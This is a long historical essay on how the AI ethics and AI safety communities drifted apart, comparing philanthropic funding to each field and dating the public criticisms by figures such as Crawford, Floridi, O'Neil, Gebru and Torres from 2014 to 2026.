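From 2019 the conference belonged to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. The 2019 meeting, in Atlanta, had a separate track for papers in law, policy and the humanities. Computer scientists usually publish their final results at conferences, but scholars in many other subjects need to publish in journals, so the organisers let authors present a paper and publish only a summary of it. According to ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters*, the name changed to FAccT right after the 2020 conference in Barcelona.

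FAT* and AI Now may have deepened the separation between the two fields, although their founders had other aims. In 2015, a young fairness researcher had to present at a workshop of a general machine learning conference, which a few people from AI safety also attended. By 2019, that researcher could publish, find collaborators and look for a job entirely among people interested in fairness and accountability. Effective altruist donors did not pay for that change. If money helped to separate the fields after 2016, some of it came from foundations and technology companies that funded AI ethics.

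### Were the ethics donors responding to effective altruism?

Several of the foundations had begun funding related research before Open Philanthropy had a programme on AI risk. Data & Society's *Funder List* names the Ford Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among its donors for 2015, and MacArthur, Knight and the Open Society Foundations for 2016. These grants were for research on data and technology in general, but they show that the donors reached AI ethics through subjects they already funded, without needing an example from effective altruists.

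The stated reasons for the 2017 fund are consistent with this. Hoffman said AI decisions could influence schools, health care and criminal justice while the data and code behind them stayed largely invisible. Alberto Ibargüen, president of the Knight Foundation, said algorithms inherit the values of the people who make them. Omidyar wanted designers to consider ethics from the beginning. None of the three mentioned human extinction or superintelligence, or suggested that another group of donors had the wrong priorities.

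The donors also had to explain how their fund differed from its competitors. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* credits the White House, Data & Society, the industry-backed Partnership on AI, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and AI Now with important work on AI in the previous year, and adds that there was room for all these approaches. The donors expected a university-based fund to attract a wider range of people than "industry-driven or other efforts" could. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, although it had given $5.6 million to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley less than five months before. Either the donors had not noticed this grant or they did not regard it as competition.

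Omidyar Network's position had changed by December 2023, when it announced $30 million for work on generative AI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), the money was meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Focus groups the firm had commissioned that autumn said that racial bias, deepfakes and the protection of intellectual property should come first. The firm also worried about the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, and about Congress, which was still learning about the technology and had not yet acted.

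This is the clearest case of a funder supporting AI ethics in response to the concern with existential risk. The funding came nine months after the pause letter, at the end of a year when warnings about extinction were constantly in the news. But Omidyar Network explained it in terms of which risks deserved attention, and did not mention effective altruists' grants. It also did not avoid everything associated with AI safety. One of the first recipients, the Collective Intelligence Project, planned to hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", public meetings where ordinary people would say what they wanted from AI.

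Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the previous month that ten foundations would commit more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. A larger effort, Humanity AI, followed in 2025. In MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten foundations promise to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Omidyar Network and MacArthur lead the coalition, which also includes Ford and Mozilla. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". His criticism was aimed at AI companies, as Crawford's had been in 2017.

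Some of the coalition's money goes to the institutions that the 2017 fund supported. In 2026 the coalition announced its first shared grants, worth $8 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, each received $500,000, and Data & Society is leading a $3 million project on how communities can influence AI. Another $10 million was for a competition that opened in September, inviting American nonprofits to propose projects in which workers, artists, students or teachers set the goals (Humanity AI, 2026).

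Foundations in the coalition also make their own grants that count towards the $500 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for AI Now to expand its work on national security. Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was for broadly the same subject. The two groups of donors have therefore funded research on some of the same questions, at different institutions.

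### Which field had more money?

AI ethics may have been the better-funded field for a short time. In early 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated that AI safety organisations had spent $1.75 million in 2014 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast about $9 million for 2017. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund alone had just raised $27 million, three times that forecast. Its donors meant to spend the money over several years, but the total was more than three and a half times what Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk by October 2016.

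| Year | Main commitments to AI ethics | EA money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Foundation grants to groups such as Data & Society | About $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy, to early October |
| 2017 | $27 million fund, of which $7.6 million granted | $30 million to OpenAI over three years |
| 2019 | $750,000 for early-stage projects | $55 million to the Georgetown centre over five years |
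| 2023 | More than $200 million promised by ten foundations | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | $500 million promised over five years | $351 million from Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | More than $18 million from Humanity AI's shared fund | More than $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The AI ethics figures are mostly pledges, and they cover subjects as varied as self-driving cars and the rights of artists. They leave out university salaries and what technology companies spent on their own fairness teams. The EA figures are mostly grants for a narrower subject, but some of the largest went to organisations, such as OpenAI, that also did work other than AI safety.

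Even a rough comparison casts doubt on one version of the funding explanation, that people in AI ethics turned hostile because AI safety had grown rich. AI safety had little money until March 2017. The grant to OpenAI then brought the two sides roughly level, and the 2019 Georgetown grant probably put AI safety ahead. The foundations' promises of 2023 make it less clear which side had more after that. They came to more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave for AI safety that year, but no one said how quickly the money would be spent.

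The gap since then is much clearer. Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year across all five of its subjects. Coefficient Giving committed about $350 million to AI safety alone in 2025 and expects to commit at least $1 billion in 2026. Other AI safety donors are growing quickly too. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the running total on Longview Philanthropy's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That $177 million increase is more than six times the entire 2017 fund. An AI ethics researcher would be right to complain today that AI safety gets most of the philanthropic money, but an AI safety researcher could have made the same complaint about AI ethics in January 2017.

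## When did public hostility first appear?

The first attacks came before either field had much money. In spring 2015 Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who studies the ethics of digital technology, called the fear of superintelligent machines "irresponsibly distracting". Kate Crawford made a similar complaint in June 2016, shortly before she co-chaired the AI Now symposium. She appears to have been the first person working on algorithmic discrimination to do so. Neither blamed effective altruists or Open Philanthropy.

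Many people outside AI ethics were making fun of AI risk before the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety began. Some of their arguments later reappeared in AI ethics, but their objections are not evidence that the two fields were already in conflict.

### Doubters outside AI ethics

On 14 November 2014, a few months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) described belief in superhuman machines as a new religion, with an all-powerful being whom people are supposed to regard with awe. John Brockman, who introduced the talk, wrote that news reports about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had prompted it. Both men had been warning that AI might threaten humanity.

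Part of Lanier's argument was about present harm. Translation software matches new text against millions of examples by human translators, and companies collect fresh examples every day without paying for them. If people think of the software as an independent mind, they overlook the translators, whose pay falls even though the software still needs them. Lanier also imagined cheap drones that anyone could print at home and use to kill people. He thought society would have to find a way to stop the drones whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI program controlled them, and he called the focus on AI "a massive misdirection" from that political problem.

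This is close to what people in AI ethics said later. But Lanier was concerned about pay and manipulation, not discrimination, and the first FAT/ML workshop was still four weeks away. He did mention misdirected money, but his example was the Human Brain Project, a publicly funded European neuroscience programme.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to the Edge discussion within four days. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) said that some participants had fallen for common misconceptions and probably had not had time to read Bostrom's book. The tone is a little condescending, but MIRI was answering general doubters, and no fairness researchers took part in the exchange.

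Some machine learning researchers were just as dismissive as Lanier. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) collects several of their remarks. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, said that worrying about future AI was like worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a reply that November.

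These arguments were about forecasting and took place mostly among people who build AI. Someone can agree with Ng about superintelligence and still see nothing wrong with using software to help sentence defendants. Ng and Etzioni therefore don't represent AI ethics, although all three groups of critics sometimes made the same jokes.

### Floridi's article of 2015

Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, written for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, is harder to classify. He divided the debate into two "churches", one that expects superintelligent machines and another that insists machines can never think, and said both were wrong. "H.A.L" stands for "Humanity At Large", because he thought the serious risk was that people would misuse ordinary technology.

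He had once found the first church merely funny, but he changed his mind after Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk joined it, because he thought their support had turned a joke into "a real concern". He also objected that it drew attention away from evils such as famine, terrorism and environmental disaster, and called it "a rich-world preoccupation".

Whether this was an attack by one field on the other depends on how broadly we define AI ethics. Floridi worked on privacy and had advised Google on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to remove links about them. This work falls well within AI ethics if the term means the study of harm from systems in use. But he did not do fairness research, and his list of neglected evils does not include discrimination.

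Floridi's article appeared after Musk's gift of January 2015 but before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant that August, so he could not have been reacting to that grant. He did not complain about Musk's gift either. His only suspicion about money concerned technology companies. Google was buying AI firms, and he warned readers not to trust predictions from people with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you".

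Floridi (2016) repeated the attack for a larger audience on 25 January 2016, in the Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He began with Musk's warnings and wrote, "Luckily, Mr Musk is mistaken."

### Crawford's article of June 2016

The attack that later writers remember is Crawford's *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which the New York Times published online on 25 June 2016 and in the Sunday paper the next day. Crawford began with people in technology who thought AI threatened human existence. Warnings by "luminaries like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom", she wrote, "have attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this hand-wringing and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

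The problem she meant was discrimination. She explained that a program trained mostly on photos of white people will be worse at recognising everyone else. Her most serious example came from ProPublica's investigation of court software, published the month before. She pointed out that nobody outside the company that made the software could explain its skewed scores, because the company kept its formulas secret.

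At the end of the article, she turned to people worried about superintelligence. She described the loudest of them as "affluent white men" and suggested that for them the biggest threat might be a machine that replaced them as "apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". Boing Boing, a popular blog, quoted this passage with approval and summed up the article more bluntly, asking why "rich white guys" behaved as if the main danger were a machine out of the *Terminator* films.

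Ng and Lanier had said that believers in superintelligence were mistaken about technology. Crawford objected that privileged people were choosing which dangers counted, and that they chose one that could hurt them. She did not argue that superintelligence was impossible, so a safety researcher could not answer her with a better forecast, as one could answer Ng. Her criticism was about whose interests the field served, and people find that much harder to take as an ordinary disagreement.

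The hostility seems to have been one-sided at this point. Nine days earlier the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had received Musk's gift, had published a friendly report on the first two White House workshops on AI. In that report, *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, Conn (2016) described Crawford's talk about accountability and programs that work as "black boxes". Many speakers had said that short-term problems should come before the long-term ones FLI cared about most, and Conn replied that solving the short-term problems would also help with far more advanced AI. The White House made room for both subjects, since its next workshop, on 28 June, was about safety and control.

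Crawford also had her own event to prepare, the AI Now symposium, which took place twelve days after her article went online. According to Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, it had support from Google Open Research and from Microsoft Research, where she worked. An article in a national newspaper was a good way to explain the need for a meeting on near-term problems.

### Which money did she mean?

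Crawford did complain about money, so it is worth checking how much EA money there was to complain about. These are the main events in order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out |
| November 2014 | Edge publishes Lanier's talk |
| January 2015 | Musk promises $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| Spring 2015 | Floridi calls fears of superintelligence distracting |
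| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy gives the institute $1,186,000 |
| 6 May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority |
| 23 May 2016 | ProPublica publishes "Machine Bias" |
| 25 June 2016 | Crawford's article appears in The New York Times |
| 7 July 2016 | The AI Now symposium meets |
| 29 August 2016 | Berkeley announces Russell's centre and Open Philanthropy's $5.6 million |
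| October 2016 | Crawford and Calo publish their article in *Nature* |
| November 2017 | The AI Now Institute opens |

Musk's gift fits her words best. It was public and worth millions of dollars, and she named him in the same sentence. Open Philanthropy had given no more than about $2 million for AI risk by then, mostly to add to the grant programme Musk had started. An objection to all the money for AI risk would include Open Philanthropy's share, but that was a small part of the total.

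Karnofsky's posts had been public for seven weeks, and a reader could have learned from them that more funding was coming. But he had written that the priority would at first mean mostly staff time, and he named no large grant. Nothing in Crawford's complaint suggests that she had read the posts. The Berkeley grant was two months away and the $30 million for OpenAI nine months away, so neither could have been part of the "millions".

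She may have had effective altruists in mind without naming them. Other critics had already connected the movement with money for AI risk. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference, and left worried about how seriously people there took AI. *Effective Altruism* (2020), a blog post by an outsider to the movement, still treats his article as a useful collection of objections. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan cited Matthews's article in a review of *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism. In a passage quoted in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a post on the movement's forum, she asked why anyone would buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". She also named Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Musk as major supporters of research on existential risk.

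The connection was in print before Crawford wrote, and at least one critic had placed Musk among the movement's natural allies. But Matthews and Srinivasan were asking whether effective altruists had lost sight of the world's poor, and the rival cause they raised for the money was malaria. Effective altruists answered in the same terms, so the dispute was about the best use of charity and did not involve AI ethics. One of them wrote *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, which praised Matthews's earlier reporting on the movement but complained about errors of fact and thin background research.

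Crawford could have named effective altruism but named Musk and Bostrom instead. The most natural reading is that she objected to famous and wealthy men and the resources they attracted, without distinguishing between donors. The opening sentence of the best-known early attack did show resentment of private funding for AI risk, which partly supports people who blame money. But that resentment was not directed at effective altruists in particular, and most of the money was not theirs.

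### The article in *Nature*

Four months later Crawford made a fuller case with Ryan Calo, a law professor who had also helped organise the White House workshops. They repeated that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. But most of their article proposes research. They wrote that hospitals and courts had begun to rely on AI, and that there was no agreed method for measuring its effects on people over time.

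They discussed three existing ways of dealing with the effects of AI on society, and considered all of them useful but insufficient:

- Companies follow the law and good practice, and fix problems after the public complains.
- Designers find out what the people affected care about and build those values into the product. Crawford and Calo objected that this usually assumes someone will build the product, when the better decision may be to leave it alone.
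- Philosophers and others use thought experiments. These had "dominated the public debate" in the previous few years, and the most discussed was the machine that escapes human control. Another was the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought the car example ignored larger questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport.

They wanted to add "social-systems analysis", which follows a system's effects on everyone involved, from the first idea to regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It generally worked well, but its instructions were to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, and the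 program classed them as low-risk. A researcher had to understand how both the hospital and the program worked to find the error.

Crawford and Calo also cited an AI safety paper on interrupting AI systems, which Laurent Orseau wrote with a researcher from Bostrom's institute. They described it as Google's proposal for a "red button" and classed it as good practice by companies, apparently without connecting it to the fears they were criticising.

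They also criticized people who did not share those fears. Many AI researchers rejected the idea of a singularity, they wrote, but still supported putting "relatively untested" systems into social institutions. This is the clearest sign that the AI ethics dispute was separate from the one between Bostrom and the doubters.

The article also has more about money than the first one. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest "much more" in the kind of research they described, and called the next FAT/ML workshop a promising sign. They did not ask anyone to spend less on AI risk or mention any donor to it. Three months later, five donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, so some foundations already had similar ideas.

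### Did safety researchers attack AI ethics?

Dismissive remarks from the safety side are harder to find in these years. Karnofsky had written in May 2016 that existing AI systems "currently pose few risks", which many people in AI ethics would have found insulting. But he said it in passing, while explaining his priorities, and did not mention anyone who disagreed.

The first angry exchange seems to date from October 2017, and neither writer was an AI safety researcher. Cathy O'Neil, who had blogged about the first FAT/ML workshop, announced in *Essays* (2017) that Boston Review had published her "Know Thy Futurist" that morning, 4 October. According to e-flux's *Know Thy Futurist*, which reprints part of it, she sorted futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they are worried. She observed that the optimists tended to be rich, white and male, and that the pessimists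 more often came from marginalised groups.

Five days later Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists, published a furious reply, *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He accused O'Neil of judging people by their race, sex and money without asking whether their predictions were true. He was most annoyed by her claim that for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world where automated decisions already put them on the losing side. He told the average person that they would notice if the singularity went badly, "Because you will be very, very dead." He also noted that her five examples of technology worth worrying about were all forms of algorithmic bias.

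Yet Alexander also insisted that there was no real conflict. He compared the two groups to climate scientists who study hurricanes and climate scientists who study flooded cities, and thought it would be ridiculous to make them enemies. He cited the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, organised by people mainly interested in the far future. By his account, the organisers invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave them plenty of time, and the conference ended with principles that called for work on both kinds of problem. Another response, *Defense against discourse*, appeared on LessWrong. Its writer used to find essays like O'Neil's "inexplicable and annoying", but now thought them "sad but reasonable".

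This exchange is more closely connected to effective altruism than Crawford's article was. O'Neil had linked to a post of Alexander's about the movement, according to a commenter on her blog, so she evidently knew of it. By then Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI. But e-flux's summary and Alexander's reply both describe her essay as being about what kind of people futurists are. If she had accused effective altruists of buying influence over AI research, Alexander would surely have complained about that too.

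### When scholars noticed two sides

Seth Baum, who runs a small institute for research on global catastrophes, was one of the first to describe the dispute as a division between two groups. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 6 October 2016, Baum (2016) said that experts were divided over superintelligence, and quoted Crawford as one of those who thought it a distraction. He wanted both sides to support research that would help with both near and distant problems. A drone that kills civilians along with terrorists and a future machine that harms people while trading shares both do damage as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

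In his longer 2018 paper, Baum calls the groups "presentists" and "futurists", and describes the debate between them as "sometimes bitter". The groups don't exactly match AI ethics and AI safety, because his presentists include Crawford but also Ng and most ordinary AI researchers, many of whom had no interest in social problems. Baum therefore proposed a different division, with people who develop AI for its own sake on one side and people who care about its effects on society on the other, whether they worried about biased courts or human extinction.

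He rewrote the opening of Crawford's article to show how it could be done. In his version, the "millions of dollars" and the "multitude of conferences" refer to AI research as a whole, and the distraction is the celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph, which obscures two serious problems, discrimination and existential risk.

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also described a debate in "two camps". Their article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, refers more cautiously to "two seemingly separate communities" and calls the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, which could affect how AI turns out in the long run, and that people working on privacy or bias could learn from the other group's forecasting. They would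 hardly have needed to make this case if the two groups had already been working together.

The division was still loose enough in 2020 that *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) opened by describing a single growing "AI ethics and society community" that wanted AI to be safe and beneficial. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented the paper at one of the main AI ethics conferences. They would probably not have opened it that way if they had thought the two fields were hostile to each other.

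### Was publicity the cause?

Baum attributes the attacks to a sharp rise in attention to long-term AI after Bostrom's book, comments by celebrities, and campaigning by groups such as FLI. He writes that this "sparked backlash" from people who cared about the present, and he quotes Crawford's opening as typical. His explanation does not involve grants, and his paper does not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy.

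The dates support him. Bostrom's book and the warnings from Hawking and Musk came before all of these attacks, while Open Philanthropy's first AI grant came after two of them. The critics' stated reasons also support him. News stories prompted Lanier's talk, Floridi blamed endorsements by famous people, and Crawford and Calo complained about the public debate. Baum also cites research from 2007 on a similar dispute in nanotechnology, where most researchers wanted attention and funding to go to present work rather than to possible transformations in the distant future. Effective altruism was not named until 2011, so this kind of dispute can arise without it.

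Publicity probably explains whom Crawford attacked in her article, but it does not fully explain the timing, because Bostrom's book was almost two years old by then. ProPublica's "Machine Bias" had just given her new evidence of harm, in an example that any newspaper reader could understand. That report and her own symposium help to explain why she made the attack that month.

Publicity and money are also harder to separate than Baum's account suggests. Tallinn paid for the conference in Puerto Rico that led to FLI's open letter, and Musk's gift made headlines because it was large. Private donors had kept Bostrom's institute going for years before he published his book. Money therefore helped create some of the attention that annoyed people in AI ethics. But little of it was clearly EA money, and none of it before spring 2015 came from an Open Philanthropy AI grant.

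If large grants had been the main provocation, complaints about them should have followed soon after. Open Philanthropy's award to OpenAI in March 2017 was about four times as large as everything it had given for AI risk by the previous October. O'Neil's essay and the launch of the AI Now Institute both came within the next eight months. O'Neil's critics were responding to an essay about privilege. Before the launch, Meredith Whittaker criticised discussions of AI risk for focusing on "the distant future".

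## When did effective altruist money become a target?

Effective altruist money became a prominent target for people in AI ethics in late 2022. That was more than six years after Crawford's article and more than five after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The philosopher Émile Torres had attacked the moral ideas behind some of the money in 2021. A magazine criticised the donors' spending in October 2022. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed that November, and a few weeks later Timnit Gebru blamed effective altruism for dangerous AI.

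### Google, then longtermism

Gebru's best-known dispute was with her employer, Google, and had nothing to do with effective altruists. The company, which also paid for a good deal of fairness research, forced her out in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper she had written with the linguist Emily Bender, her colleague Margaret Mitchell and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

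Losing the job changed who paid for her work. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and in 2021 the Ford and MacArthur foundations each gave it $1 million. Like many safety researchers, she now depended on philanthropy, but from different donors.

Torres was a former longtermist who had spent several months at the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn helped to found. In July 2021 they attacked their former beliefs in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Longtermists care so much about extinction because of all the people who might live later, and Torres showed how this reasoning can put those future people ahead of people alive today. Bostrom had calculated that 10²³ people could exist if humanity settled the nearby part of the universe. Helping just 0.00000000001 percent of them would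 mean helping 10 billion people, ten times as many as someone would help by lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty.

Torres's main example was climate change. Tallinn had told an interviewer that it would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control, and Torres traced this opinion to Bostrom and other longtermist philosophers.

In the article, Torres mentioned that Tallinn and Musk had given large sums to Bostrom's institute, that Nick Beckstead had overseen tens of millions of dollars in funding for it, and that Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. But Torres used these gifts mainly to show that rich people like the philosophy because it "tells them exactly what they want to hear". Torres came closest to complaining about resources when they quoted Bostrom's warning against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", but the people they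 described as losing out were the world's poor and the victims of climate change. They did not mention algorithmic discrimination or grants for AI ethics.

Torres also had a personal grievance. Three colleagues had pulled out of joint projects with Torres after an earlier critique, and Torres said longtermists had pressured them to do so.

In October 2021 Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon. Gebru, one of the best-known people in AI ethics, later quoted the essay in a series of tweets criticising longtermism and the field of AI safety. One effective altruist asked others to answer her kindly and thoughtfully, fearing that careless replies would make the movement look bad. At that point, the moral case against longtermism was still mostly about ideas rather than money.

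### Autumn 2022

The complaint about money appeared shortly before the scandal. On 17 October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described donors pouring millions into political action committees, which spend money on American elections, and into projects such as Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. It called the dangers these donors worried about "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". It also noted that philosophers and people in philanthropy had long accused the movement of avoiding structural problems, and that such charges were "only intensifying as EA's pockets deepen".

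This is the best contemporary evidence that criticism grew with the money. FTX still seemed solvent and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so neither the FTX scandal nor ChatGPT can explain the criticism. But it came mainly from philosophy and philanthropy rather than AI ethics.

FTX failed in November. On the 14th Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert spending a year at OpenAI, lectured on AI safety to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas at Austin. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that "AI ethics and AI alignment are two communities that despise each other", which has become the standard description of the quarrel. He compared them to Monty Python's People's Front of Judea and Judean People's Front, which want the same thing and loathe each other. Olle Häggström (2022), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, warmly recommended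 the talk on his blog.

People often repeat Aaronson's remark with "AI safety" in place of "AI alignment", which makes his claim broader than it was. He used "AI safety" for the whole subject and "alignment" for those who think the main danger is a superintelligent machine that kills everyone. He was also a newcomer with five months' experience, passing on something he had needed to learn, so his remark is weak evidence of how the hostility began. It is still reasonable evidence that insiders took the hostility for granted before ChatGPT.

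He gave two reasons for the hostility. Each community thinks the other is "completely missing the point", and people in AI ethics are almost all on the political left, while those in alignment are often centrists or libertarians. He did not mention grants, although he had opened the lecture by saying that he had thought of entering an essay contest run by Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which no longer existed.

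Around the end of the month, WIRED published Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of “AI Safety”*. She argued that the movement had shaped the research agenda for AI and helped create a race to build harmful systems. Crawford had complained in 2016 that money and attention were going to an imaginary problem. Gebru's charge was more serious because she accused people who claimed to be preventing a disaster of helping to cause one. Her article is also the first of these attacks in which a leading AI ethics researcher made effective altruism the main subject.

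### The two statements of 2023

The pause letter followed on 22 March 2023 and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. On 31 March she and her co-authors, Gebru, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply.

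The funding discussed in the coverage was again largely Musk's. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor it listed. Critics also addressed the beliefs of the people around Musk. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had linked the letter's organisers and supporters to longtermism, which some critics trace to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity through selective breeding. Torres had been making this argument since 2021, and it now had a much larger audience.

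On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement does not mention funding. Its critics mostly distrusted the companies, whose leaders were warning the public about a technology they were still racing to build. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and *Nature* urged people in an editorial to stop talking about doomsday when AI already posed risks.

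Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected nine complaints of this kind made between June and November 2023. In the passages he quoted, only Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, objected that resources were going to the wrong place. None of the nine named effective altruism. Most objected that talk of extinction was taking attention from better subjects or distorting regulation.

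People outside AI ethics also made the complaint. Two of the nine critics worked in the industry: Aidan Gomez, who runs an AI company, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) also lists Clegg, Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among those who say existential risk distracts from current problems. A company that wants lighter rules for powerful models can make the same argument as a researcher who wants stricter rules for hiring software.

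Some people in AI ethics objected to the idea of a quarrel between two fields. In a blog post that OODA Loop quoted, Bender recalled telling journalists that talk of a "schism" was "ahistorical", because some people were making noise about fantasies of all-powerful machines while others were trying to address actual harm. Like others, she suspected that the two groups had never been one, but she did not draw the usual conclusion that they should now be reconciled.

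### The fullest accusation

In 2024 Gebru and Torres brought their arguments together in "The TESCREAL Bundle", an article in *First Monday*. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism (the wish to improve human beings with technology). According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace all seven to nineteenth- and twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do almost any intellectual task.

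They also name eight current and former billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried, Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, who together gave "tens of billions of dollars" to the bundle. They say this money has helped pay for the race, which diverts resources from more useful research, and that companies can call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products.

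That sum must include much more than grants for AI safety. Even $10 billion would be about thirty times the $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to the field between 2017 and 2023. Andreessen's money is especially hard to count as AI safety funding, because he thinks the greater danger is that excessive caution will slow AI down. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the article, also highlights a cryptocurrency tycoon's gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which is nearly twice Open Philanthropy's total for those seven years. It is debatable whether that gift, like Tallinn's, counts as EA money. But the grants at the centre of the funding explanation were a small part of what Gebru and Torres were attacking.

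Others doubted that the TESCREAL bundle was a single thing. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Torres's answer, which Häggström sets out but disagrees with, is that people in AI safety may want to slow AI down today, but many hope for a wonderful future with superintelligence and will join those who want to build it as fast as possible once they think it is safe.

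### Did the hostility rise with the money?

The attacks and the money did not grow together.

| Date | Public criticism | Money the critics had in view | EA money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Crawford | "Millions" drawn in by Musk's and Bostrom's warnings | At most about $2 million from Open Philanthropy so far |
| 2021 | Torres | Gifts from Tallinn and Musk | About $48 million a year from Open Philanthropy, on average, from 2017 to 2023 |
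| October 2022 | MIT Technology Review | The Future Fund and election spending | About $32 million from the Future Fund by August |
| Late 2022 | Gebru | Effective altruism's | The Future Fund had closed |
| Spring 2023 | Mitchell and others | The Future of Life Institute's supporters | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 |
| 2024 | Gebru and Torres | "Tens of billions" from billionaires | About $64 million from Open Philanthropy, by the same count as for 2023 |

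Open Philanthropy's grants of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to Georgetown in 2019 provoked no well-known attacks from people in AI ethics. Complaints surged in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were slightly below their average since 2017. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million that year, but this only roughly made up for the loss of the Future Fund.

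The money's visibility probably mattered more than its amount. Open Philanthropy's early grants went mostly to laboratories and universities, and few people outside them had reason to notice. Bankman-Fried was a celebrity who spent heavily on politics. When his exchange collapsed, critics who had struggled to interest the public in the philosophy of the far future could point to a widely reported scandal.

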